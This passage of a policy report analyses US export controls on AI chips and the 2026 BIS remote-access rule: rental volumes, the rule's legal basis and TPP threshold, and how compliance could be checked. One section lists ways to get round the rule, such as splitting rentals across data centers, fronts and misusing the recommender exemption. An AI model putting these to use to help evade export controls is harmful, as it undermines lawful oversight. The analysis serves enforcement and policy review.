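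That doubling is the combined effect of closing off remote access, stopping smuggling and withdrawing the H200 licenses. If American compute stays the same, a doubled lead means that Chinese companies lose half of theirs. IFP's figures imply that 32 percent of China's compute in 2027 will be rented, which would be nearly two-thirds of that loss. Removing only the rented compute would raise a lead of 6 times to almost 9, while stopping only smuggling and H200 sales would raise it to a little over 7. These are rough estimates, because the two organizations used different models.

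Rental should matter most at first because a cloud company can give a rented chip to another customer, whereas enforcement can stop the next smuggled server but can't retrieve one already running in Shenzhen. The Business Times reports that data centers in Asia have begun to approach American clients to replace Chinese ones, so American companies may gain some of the compute that Chinese companies lose.

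The effect of canceling the H200 licenses is harder to estimate because it depends mainly on what Beijing would otherwise have allowed. If only about 40,000 H200s have reached the mainland, canceling the licenses would take away almost nothing China has today. But BIS has approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. If Nvidia resumed shipping and Beijing let them all in, they would provide nearly as much compute as Chinese companies now rent.

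By 2030, China's own chip production matters more than renting chips abroad. Under strict enforcement, Rhodium expects a 17-fold American lead in computing power if Chinese production grows slowly and a 5-fold lead if it grows fast. Compared with supervised rental, strict enforcement more than triples the lead if production grows slowly, but only raises it from 3-fold to 5-fold if production grows fast. People who expect Huawei to catch up soon therefore have less reason to care about cloud rental, unless they think the next two or three years will be decisive.

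### What developers get from rented chips

Renting abroad gives Chinese developers chips that they can't easily get at home. Garcia Herrero puts Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 at 55 to 75 percent below the H100. Smuggled Nvidia chips are as fast as legally sold ones, but ChinaTalk says Nvidia won't service them, which may limit their use in large clusters. Chinese data centers are also smaller. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has about 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

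The most direct evidence concerns Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter told Reuters in November that the company expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. If the pace of releases depended on compute alone, at least half of the computing behind a new Kimi model would be happening abroad. The sources were anonymous, and people close to Moonshot might exaggerate to persuade Beijing to let in more H200s. But the claim deserves some weight, because a company doesn't usually want its investors to hear that its next product may be six months late. The flagship model of Z.AI, another Chinese developer, was already late for other reasons, and the new rule could delay it further. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes similar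 trouble across the industry.

Chinese models have, however, stayed close to American ones with far less compute. IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training, while the best Chinese models trail by about six and a half months. It attributes much of this to distillation. If a 16-fold disadvantage sets a lab back only half a year, losing another third of its compute may not stop it from competing. The loss could still hurt more than one would expect from that ratio, because a lab needs some minimum number of good chips to train a large model at all, and a national average is weak evidence of whether Moonshot has that many.

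### Training in one country, answering in another

Training and inference put different demands on a data center, so a company may do them in different places. In a training run, thousands of chips each work on part of the problem and must exchange results after every small step, so they need to be close together and connected by very fast links. The engineers can be anywhere, since an ordinary internet connection is enough to watch the run.

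ByteDance and Alibaba train language models on American chips in third countries, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use overseas chips for large-scale training, because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. This seems mistaken because, as a reader commented on the article, the delay between Beijing and Johor would be a serious problem only if a lab split one training run between the two cities. The reader thought that China's restrictions on sending users' data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

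Inference is easier to divide up. One server, or a few together, can hold a complete copy of a model and answer requests without exchanging data with the other copies. A company can therefore spread the work over many sites and use weaker chips for some of it. Distance adds little to the wait for a long answer, because a signal takes around a tenth of a second to travel from China to Southeast Asia and back, and the answer takes many times that to generate. For Chinese users, the rules on personal data are again a stronger reason than delay to keep the servers in China.

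This explains the pattern the House Select Committee described, in which Chinese developers train abroad and run simpler inference at home. SemiAnalysis thinks the remote-access rule may reverse this, with labs training in China and running inference overseas, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would make sense, because a large training run needs the kind of big block of chips that now requires a license, while a company can rent inference capacity in small amounts from many providers.

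The switch would strain labs, though, because they would have to train on whatever chips they have in China, including the Nvidia chips that now serve their customers. Moonshot has little capacity to spare. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* recounts that the company came near the limit of its servers and stopped taking new subscriptions while it added capacity. Because training and serving customers would compete for the same chips, a lab that loses overseas inference can fall behind in research even if it never trained anything abroad.

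### What would settle the question

Cloud companies' billing records would largely settle how much computing power Chinese developers rent abroad. American cloud providers have about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, so a few companies could report on most of the world's supply. ChinaTalk asked the four largest what share of their compute serves companies based in China, and none would say. The most useful figure would be the chip-hours sold each year to customers with a Chinese parent company, with long training jobs counted separately, because a chip count alone doesn't show whether a customer used the chips for a week or a year. Smaller providers in Southeast Asia would also have to report, since ChinaTalk found that Chinese use of such companies is what researchers understand least.

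The remote-access rule should produce some of this information. Providers have until 17 February 2027 to get a license or cut off the customers it covers, and BIS will learn from their applications who rents what. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 has already fallen slightly, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to an index cited by The Business Times. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule. At the November price, that would pay for about 200,000 B300s for one year or 40,000 for five, so the total is a poor guide to how many chips Chinese customers had until someone publishes the length of the contracts.

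Release dates could be a misleading test of the rental restrictions. American companies tightened their defenses against distillation at about the same time as the government restricted rental, so either could explain a late model. A lab might also stay on schedule by training a smaller model. It would be more informative to know how much compute went into each new Chinese model and where the chips were, starting with Kimi K3 and whatever Moonshot trains after February.

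## What American law says about renting restricted chips

Until November 2026, a data center in Malaysia could rent its Nvidia chips to a company in Hangzhou without permission from the US government. The same company needed an American license to buy a single H100, even for delivery to its own office in Malaysia. The difference comes from what American law counts as an export. Two administrations and the House of Representatives tried for nearly three years to narrow this difference before the remote-access rule partly did so.

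### Why rental was lawful

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, control "items", meaning goods, software and technical know-how. Sending an item out of the United States is an export, sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and changing its user or use within one foreign country is an "in-country transfer". As BIS traditionally read these definitions, a company that rents out a chip does none of these things, because the chip stays in its rack while the customer sends in a program and gets the results back.

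BIS set out this reading in a January 2009 advisory opinion, a letter explaining how the agency interprets its rules. It concluded that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the regulations, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS treated hosted software similarly. An American company could let a foreigner use a program on its server, provided the foreigner couldn't download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology. By that reasoning, a model API isn't an export either, because the customer receives answers but not the model's weights.

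This mattered little in 2009, because Chinese companies could buy most of the servers they might have rented. It began to matter in October 2022, when BIS restricted the best AI chips, and it mattered more a year later. The 2023 rule required a license to export such chips anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba then needed a license to buy a single H100, but it could still rent 10,000 of them from a nearby data center. In the same rule, BIS expressed concern that Chinese companies would use cloud services to undermine the controls, and it invited suggestions.

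### The attempts to change it

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. The proposal would also have required the companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Its legal basis was emergency powers against malicious cyber activity, so it didn't depend on whether renting chips counts as an export.

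The proposal would mainly have produced information. A Chinese lab that gave its real name could have kept renting unless the department took further action against it. The proposal also did not cover foreign companies that rent out their own chips, as Megaspeed did in Singapore. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked the Biden order behind the reporting requirement. In June 2026 identity checks were still only a proposal, now in Moolenaar and Gottheimer's bill.

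The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 addressed rental indirectly, by limiting the supply of chips. It put most of the world, including Malaysia and Singapore, in a middle group between close allies and embargoed countries. Each country in that group could receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million over a set period, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A country could double its quota through an agreement with the US government. Fewer chips in Malaysia would have meant fewer for Chinese companies to rent there, though renting them would still not have been an export.

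The same rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, under classification number ECCN 4E091. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about 17 times the number needed to train a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. A foreign customer who trained such a model in an American data center would have needed a license to export the weights to their own country, even though they needed none to rent the chips.

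Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion rule on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that its officers would not enforce it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS also said it would replace the rule, and the replacement took 18 months.

BIS also issued guidance that day on chips used to train AI models. It warned that an exporter might need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign cloud company if the exporter knew both that the company would use them to train a model for a customer based in China or another embargoed country, and that the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A cloud company might also need a license to use chips it already had for such training.

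This guidance applied existing rules on dangerous end uses. It did not restrict ordinary commercial training, and a cloud company seldom knows what a customer will do with a model. But the guidance made an exporter's duties depend on what the exporter knew about the cloud company's customers, and it treated a new use of an old chip as a possible transfer. Both ideas returned in the remote-access rule.

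The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive branch control exports, reexports and in-country transfers. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would add remote access to that list, so BIS could require a license for using a chip over a network even if nobody moved the chip or changed its purpose. The bill alone would not ban any rental, because BIS would still have to write the rules. The House passed an early version in September 2024, but it died in the Senate. The House passed the current version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026.

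The Senate version, S. 3519, does not appear to have become law. On 17 November 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) still referred to a pending Senate bill, without naming it. By then BIS had acted under its existing powers.

### How the remote-access rule works

BIS announced the rule in mid-November, and it took effect on the 19th. It is an "interim final rule", meaning the agency puts it into force first and takes comments afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the Commerce Department relied on the 2018 act to skip the usual advance notice and comment. The act exempts export controls from most of the procedural law that binds other agencies and most of the related court review. BIS may revise the rule after reading the comments, but companies have to comply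 in the meantime.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must interpret the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted it, according to the BIS announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written. The rule calls AI chips "SI semiconductors" because, under a recent executive order, the government writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write "artificial intelligence".

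The rule's new section of the regulations, 15 CFR 744.24, is an end-use control, which BIS has long applied to goods such as pumps and machine tools. A pump that needs no license when it is going to a brewery, for example, may need one when it is going to a missile plant. Likewise, a shipment of AI chips now needs a license if the shipper knows that they are going to a data center that will supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule does not declare that rental is an export, and Wiley concludes that it narrows the 2009 position considerably without overturning it.

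Whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must get the license. That could be Nvidia, a server maker, a distributor in Singapore that ships to Thailand, or the data center itself. The control covers advanced chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

American export controls can apply to a sale between two Asian companies because the foreign direct product rule extends them to goods made abroad with American technology. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but they remain subject to American rules wherever they go. A manufacturer can't avoid those rules by building the chips into a foreign server. Many foreign products are exempt from American controls if only a small share of their value comes from controlled American parts, but Morrison Foerster explains that this exception does not apply here.

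The license requirement depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction. The regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that a fact is true, and officials can infer it if someone ignores obvious signs or deliberately avoids finding out, so a distributor gains little by not asking who will use the chips. The rule also requires exporters and data centers to check their customers carefully, including whether persons in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them.

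The control applies to customers whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. That group has more than 20 members, including China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS has applied the same test to chip buyers since 2023. A company in Singapore is covered if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Shenzhen. Chinese founders and engineers do not by themselves bring a company under the control if it has its headquarters in Singapore and no parent elsewhere.

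**Which services count.** According to the preamble of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the control covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, supplied "to or for" such a company. "Indirect" presumably covers a reseller who rents chips from a data center and rents them out again. "For" seems to cover a provider that runs a training job on the customer's behalf, the kind of managed service IAPS thought the Senate bill would miss. The same words might cover a model API, since it runs on chips too, but only a very large API customer would use enough computing power to matter.

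### The threshold in chips

A data center can serve Chinese companies without a license as long as it supplies no more than 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP, which is the sum of the TPP scores of all the chips. BIS already prescribed this calculation for license applications before the new rule, as the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile show.

An H100 scores 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit of 12,000,000. (The Diffusion Rule's figures are consistent with this score, since 790 million divided by 50,000 chips is 15,800 each.) Companies usually install H100s in servers of eight. A group of 94 servers has 752 chips and totals 11.9 million, which is below the limit, and adding a 95th server raises the total to 12.03 million.

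It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. By Nvidia's specifications, each Blackwell chip in a GB200 rack can do 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second without sparsity, which gives a TPP of 10,000 × 4 = 40,000. Its 8-bit rate is half as high, so the TPP is the same at 8 bits. Chips in the later GB300 are 50% faster at 4-bit arithmetic, which gives each a TPP of 60,000, but they are no faster at 8 bits.

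| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 servers of eight chips |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 300 | Just over four racks of 72 chips |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 | Just under three racks of 72 chips |

These quantities differ in usefulness. For training at 8 or 16 bits, 200 GB300 chips do about two-thirds as much work as 300 GB200s, because the GB300's higher score comes from 4-bit arithmetic. The H200 has the same score as the H100 but is better at inference, so a Chinese company that wants to serve users gets more out of the allowance with H200s than with H100s.

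The limit is low for training a large model but ample for fine-tuning one. At 40 percent of peak speed, 757 H100s would take about seven and a half months to train a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, but only a few minutes to fine-tune it on 100 million tokens. The known commercial deals are far above the limit. At 40,000 TPP per chip, INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia would come to nearly eight times the limit, and Tencent's 15,000 in Japan to 50 times.

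TPP measures a chip's speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips. On a plain reading, renting 800 H100s for a weekend exceeds the threshold and renting 700 for three years does not, although the longer rental provides hundreds of times as much computation.

A company can't stay under the limit just by dividing its chips between buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two halls on one campus that run as a single system would clearly count. It is less clear whether a cloud company's sites in Johor, Jakarta and Tokyo would, because ordinary cloud software does some of these things across whole regions. The firm suggests operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese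 customers from the rest.

It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all Chinese customers combined. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" based in a listed country, and in another to "companies" based there. If a data center rents 200 H100s to each of five unrelated Chinese firms, it is below the limit if each firm is counted separately and above it if they are counted together. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment to BIS on both the threshold and how computing power should be totaled.

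### Chips already in place

A rule that covered only new shipments would not have applied to chips already in Southeast Asia. The drafters therefore used the definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in how someone uses an item.

Suppose a data center in Johor bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 to serve Malaysian banks, and in March 2027 it agrees to rent 900 of them to a game developer in Guangzhou. The operator needs a license before the rental begins, even though no chip leaves the building, because the rule restricts the new customer's use of the chips. It would also need one if it had bought the chips secondhand, because the rule applies to whoever has them now. A Chinese customer that already rents 700 H100s would also take the data center over the threshold by renting 100 more.

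Data centers that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". Oddly, the drafters did not call the continued service a violation. They may have doubted that they could, because a data center that keeps serving the same customer has not changed the use of its chips. The threat is still serious, because a cloud company that can't buy the next generation of Nvidia chips will lose its other customers too.

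BIS also gave some shipments already in transit when the rule took effect a separate 30-day period to arrive.

### Exemptions and licenses

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which video, post or product to show someone next. BIS reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters a great deal to ByteDance and Alibaba, whose businesses depend on them. It also makes the license requirement depend on what a customer does with the chips, which a cloud company may find hard to verify.

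For everything else, BIS will review license applications case by case. This is more lenient than its policy on sales, which presumes denial when a Chinese company applies to buy Blackwell chips. On paper, a Chinese developer has a better chance of renting a Blackwell in Thailand than of buying one. Officials could refuse every application, or approve rentals from cloud companies that agree to report on their customers. The supervised rental that Rhodium Group examined would not require a new law for chips located abroad.

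The rule targets overseas data centers. Chips that stay in the United States are never exported, reexported or transferred abroad, so a Chinese company that rents them there seems to fall outside the new control. The Remote Access Security Act would also give BIS power over such access.

### The five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The government considers chips especially likely to be diverted in these countries, and the commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. All five were in the Diffusion Rule's middle group, but the new rule sets no fixed quota for them.

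Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this license, as long as the exporter reports the shipments. Microsoft can therefore equip a data center in Johor more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. Nvidia loses little if American cloud companies buy the chips that local ones can't, but Malaysian and Thai companies have reason to resent the exemption.

The exemption does not cover the control on remote access. As an American company, Oracle can bring chips into Malaysia for ByteDance's cluster in Johor without the country license, but it must still comply with section 744.24 if it supplies ByteDance with more than 12,000,000 TPP for anything other than recommender systems. Tencent's chips are in Japan, which is not one of the five countries, so only section 744.24 applies to them.

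BIS also warns that governments that tolerate evasion could face consequences including import restrictions and a lower status in the American export control system.

The new rule restores older license requirements for many other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Diffusion Rule had replaced those requirements with a worldwide one.

### Past rentals and model weights

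The rule may also affect companies that have already stopped serving Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster warns that it contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely. The industry had considered some of these arrangements legal, but BIS may now regard them as unlawful.

Such a claim could arise from the preamble, where the Bureau of Industry and Security writes that exporters already need a license to ship advanced chips "for" entities based in the listed countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg had summarized the 2023 requirement as covering exports "to" such companies. The difference could decide a case in which a Malaysian company bought 10,000 chips to fill a data center for a single Chinese tenant. The Malaysian company would be the buyer, but one could argue that the chips were for the tenant.

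Exporters would have a good defense. BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing capacity was not subject to its rules, and the sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act spent two years describing rental as a loophole that needed a new law. The government could answer that the 2009 opinion covered the rental service, not the earlier shipment of the chips. That argument is strongest if the exporter knew about the Chinese tenant from the start. A civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, and a large cluster costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Nvidia has warned its customers that the rule could expose them to lawsuits for serving Chinese clients, Morales reported.

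The new rule also abolished ECCN 4E091, the control on model weights. This changed little in practice, since BIS had never enforced it. The regulations now restrict the computing power used to train a model but have no specific control on the trained model itself. If a Chinese company trains a model on chips it rents abroad, no control specific to model weights stops it from taking the model home, whether it trained the model under a license, below the threshold or in breach of the rule. Only the general restrictions on weapons, military uses and particular blacklisted companies might still apply.

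## Gaps in the remote-access rule and how compliance can be checked

The remote-access rule works best against the kind of deal that prompted it, in which a Chinese company rents thousands of chips in one place under its own name. The operator knows its customer, the cluster is far above the threshold, and the US government can withhold the next generation of chips if the operator doesn't cooperate. Chinese developers who want to keep using American chips will look for other arrangements. Some of these are lawful, some would be fraud, and a few have unclear legal status because the rule can be read in more than one way.

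### What a lab could train below the threshold

A data center can supply Chinese companies with up to 12,000,000 TPP without a license. TPP multiplies operations per second by bit length, so in 8-bit arithmetic the limit is 12,000,000 ÷ 8 = 1.5 million trillion operations a second, or 1.5 × 10¹⁸. Suppose a lab rents exactly that much for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) and runs the chips at 40 percent of their peak:

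1.5 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations

Several Chinese labs have published enough about their open-weight models to allow a comparison of training compute. These models use only some of their weights for each token, so the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token counts only those weights. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The table below uses Meta's figure for Llama 3.1 and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

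| Model | Operations in training | Time needed at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 57 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 63 days |
| Qwen3-235B (April 2025) | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 92 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2 years |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 26 years |

So one data center could legally provide enough compute to train a leading Chinese model of 2025 in two or three months, but far too little for the largest American models of that year. Today's best models are much stronger than any in the table, and their developers seldom publish such figures.

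The times are also underestimates. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which do this arithmetic as fast as H100s. Using that many chip-hours would take five months, not two, on 757 chips, the most that fit under the threshold. DeepSeek's figure also leaves out the experiments before the final run. The allowance is more useful to a lab that starts from an existing open-weight model, because the lab can spend all its compute on improving that model.

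### Many small rentals

A lab could rent just under the limit from each of several data centers. The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", so whether this avoids the limit depends on what counts as a link. If ten unrelated companies with unconnected networks each rent 750 H100s to the same lab, the lab seems to get 7,500 chips without anyone needing a license.

The outcome is less clear if the lab connects the ten sites itself. Morrison Foerster's description of linked facilities includes those connected "through digital links", which would arguably cover a training run across ten sites. But each operator would see only its own tenth of the work, and the license requirement depends on what the operator knows.

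Ordinary training works poorly over such a network. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets groups of chips work separately for hundreds of steps before they exchange results, which makes distant sites more usable. A lab can also avoid the problem by giving each site a separate job, such as running small experiments, generating training examples or answering users.

Splitting rentals this way could help a single lab considerably, but it could hardly replace what the whole industry rents. If Chinese developers rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, they would need about 1,300 unlinked data centers, each renting them the maximum allowed. This calculation assumes that the limit covers all of a data center's Chinese customers together. Whether BIS reads it that way matters more than most of the other gaps, because if the limit applies to each customer separately,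 one large site could serve 100 unrelated Chinese companies with a total of 75,000 H100s.

### Who the customer is

Data center operators have to check for any Chinese ownership, but whether they need a license depends only on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A Singapore startup that is 40 percent owned by Chinese investors therefore calls for a closer look, but the investment alone doesn't clearly create a need for a license. Some companies move from Beijing to Singapore only on paper, and a data center operator in Johor will often struggle to distinguish them from companies that really moved.

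A front company that hides a Chinese parent is breaking the rule rather than exploiting a gap in it. A Chinese lab that rents through a reseller is probably breaking it too, but the data center's operator will find out only if it asks the reseller who its customers are and gets honest answers. If a three-month-old company orders 5,000 Blackwells and its engineers all log in from Hangzhou, the operator can't easily claim it didn't know. A more careful front would be harder to detect because it would use an older company, a local director and a connection through another country.

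An independent company outside China could also train a model and sell the weights to a Chinese lab. The data center arguably supplied the computing power "for" the lab if the lab ordered the training run, but that argument is much weaker if the lab bought the model after it was finished. BIS has also just abolished the control that specifically covered weights.

### Recommender systems

The exemption for commercial recommender systems is the most convenient gap for a company such as ByteDance, because it lets the company keep a large cluster for a legitimate purpose. The company can then train a language model on the same chips by changing the software, which the data center's operator may not notice.

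The exemption's scope is also unclear. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives online retailers and social media companies as examples of users. Those examples don't settle whether the exemption would cover a large language model that ByteDance trains to understand videos so that it can recommend them better. The same model might also write code. Newer recommender systems increasingly use the transformer design that language models are built on, so even an engineer with access to the program might have to make a judgment.

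BIS could reduce the problem by requiring companies to keep exempt work on separate machines and to log any change of use.

### Chips inside the United States

Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. A chip that stays in the country is never exported, so a Chinese lab that needs a license to rent 800 H100s in Johor can apparently rent 8,000 in Virginia without one.

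The gap is probably smaller in practice than in law. American cloud companies may well refuse such customers, since Congress is watching them closely and they need the government's goodwill for other reasons. Officials can also obtain records much more easily from a company in Virginia than from one in Johor.

American data centers matter for smuggling too. Nanos and colleagues believe the United States is the largest source of chips that smugglers reexport to China, but they do not publish the supporting data. If they are right, checks on buyers in Southeast Asia would miss most of the trade.

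### Chips from other makers

Buying chips from a company outside the United States doesn't necessarily avoid the rule. A chip that a European company designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan could fall under the same control as Nvidia's chips if its manufacture relies on American technology.

A Chinese company might instead design its own chip and pay a foreign factory to make it, but the rule makes this harder. Factories and packaging companies must already presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-center chips unless they can show otherwise. The rule removes some of the ways to overcome that presumption when the designer or its parent is in a country for which such chips need a license.

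Chips made in China are harder to control. In May 2025 BIS warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips might be violating American law, because Huawei had probably produced them in breach of export controls. A Chinese company that owns a data center in Malaysia full of Huawei equipment has little reason to heed that warning, unless it also wants to buy from Nvidia. For now, the main limit on the use of these chips abroad is supply. Huawei can't make enough for customers in China, so it has few to spare.

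### Answers instead of chips

The rule leaves open whether it covers model APIs, but the threshold is so high that few API customers could reach it. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to write each token. Chips often run far below their peak during inference. At 10 percent of peak, chips totaling 12,000,000 TPP would produce 750,000 tokens a second, or about 65 billion a day.

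At that rate, a customer could collect 10 billion tokens of answers, a very large set of training examples, in under four hours. Spreading the work over three months would use about a six-hundredth of the allowance. A limit on computing power therefore can't do much about distillation, even if BIS decides that it applies to APIs. The rule also seems not to apply if the model runs on chips in the United States.

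### What a data center can check

Checking who owns a customer requires company registers, shareholder lists and, if the customer is a private company, its cooperation. These records can reveal an undisclosed parent company in China, but not who actually uses the service. The customer has to disclose its investors, which most companies already do for a bank. The check is harder on small firms from countries with poor registers, because an honest firm there may be unable to prove that it has no Chinese parent.

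Records of chip-hours are more reliable, because a cloud company needs them to bill its customers. They show how many chips a customer used and for how long, so an inspector can check the threshold and estimate the largest model the customer could have trained. They don't show what the customer used the chips for, or what it rented elsewhere. Someone would have to combine the records of many cloud companies in many countries to find a lab that rents a little from each. The combined records would be commercially sensitive, because competitors could use them to work out when a lab was preparing a new model.

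Workload classification means inferring what kind of job is running from signs such as power use and network traffic, without reading the customer's data. In a large training run, all the chips work in step and exchange bursts of data at regular intervals. Power use stays high around the clock, with short dips when the whole cluster pauses to save its progress. A service that answers users has busier and quieter hours, and its servers exchange less data with one another. A provider can see much of this from outside the machines, even if the customer uses Nvidia's confidential computing mode.

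These signs distinguish a simple training run from a simple chatbot, but they are less clear in several important cases. In reinforcement learning, which now makes up a large part of training, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Much of that work is inference and looks like inference. Recommender systems are also hard to classify. Training one usually involves heavy traffic between all the machines, because each holds part of a huge table of users and products, but language models that split their weights across machines can produce similar traffic. A customer that knows about the monitoring can also disguise the pattern by running useless calculations, though this wastes chip time it has paid for.

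Classification is therefore more useful for deciding which customers to question than for proving a violation. It intrudes moderately on privacy. The provider doesn't see the customer's data or weights, but it learns when the customer trains and how large its models are, and some cloud companies compete with their customers. To verify that a system is a recommender, an inspector would probably need to see some of the code, which is far more intrusive.

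### What location verification adds

Some proposals would have the chip itself prove roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometers away for each millisecond of round-trip delay. If a chip replies to a server in Johor within 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 kilometers. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply.

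A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, provided nobody has copied the chip's key, but a slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away, because an ordinary network fault can also cause a delay. The method also requires trusted servers near the chips' expected locations.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have some kind of location check before export, and would require exporters to tell BIS when they learn that a chip has been diverted. It does not appear to have become law. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed optional location software for customers to install.

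Such checks would help against smuggling, but they don't limit remote access by themselves. A chip in Johor passes the test whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Guangzhou. Still, the two kinds of control support each other. If a data center reports 2,000 chips and only 1,200 respond, an inspector has a reason to visit, and chip-hour records are more credible when someone has confirmed that the chips are there.

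Customers would lose little privacy, since a chip's rough location doesn't reveal what they use it for. Buyers may worry more about what else the chip could report. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20. Nvidia denied building them. A location requirement would give Beijing another argument for domestic chips.

### Enforcement so far

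Enforcement can take a long time. The American inquiry into Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China, has stalled. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. At about $50,000 a chip, that would buy 240,000 chips, well above the company's reported imports, although some of the money may have gone to networking equipment or to orders that never arrived. If officials can't establish what happened to purchases this large, they will have trouble checking a customer who rents 2,000 chips through a reseller.

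The rule gives BIS more ways to act without a court case. It can temporarily prohibit exports to companies involved in evasion, or add them to the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a license to receive American goods. BIS added companies to the list on 23 November, four days after the rule took effect. A listing can ruin a data center that depends on Nvidia, but it threatens a shell company much less, because the owners can register another within days.

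BIS also has very few people for this work. As recently as 2025, it had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. These officers visit buyers to check that the goods are where they should be. Four of the five countries that now need licenses are in that region, and every application adds to the work. American companies that use the exemption for those countries must have monthly reports filed on their shipments. These reports should give officials a better record of where new chips go, but they cover the companies that BIS has the least reason to suspect.

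Enforcement therefore depends heavily on the governments of the five countries, because American officials can't enter a foreign data center without permission. Two of them had acted before the rule. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers suspected of containing Nvidia chips, and that July Malaysia began requiring permits for exports and transshipments of American AI chips. Both measures concern chips that leave the country. Apart from the threat of import restrictions, neither government has an obvious reason to police a Chinese customer who rents chips in a local data center, pays taxes there and breaks no local law. The exemption for American competitors may make them less willing to help.

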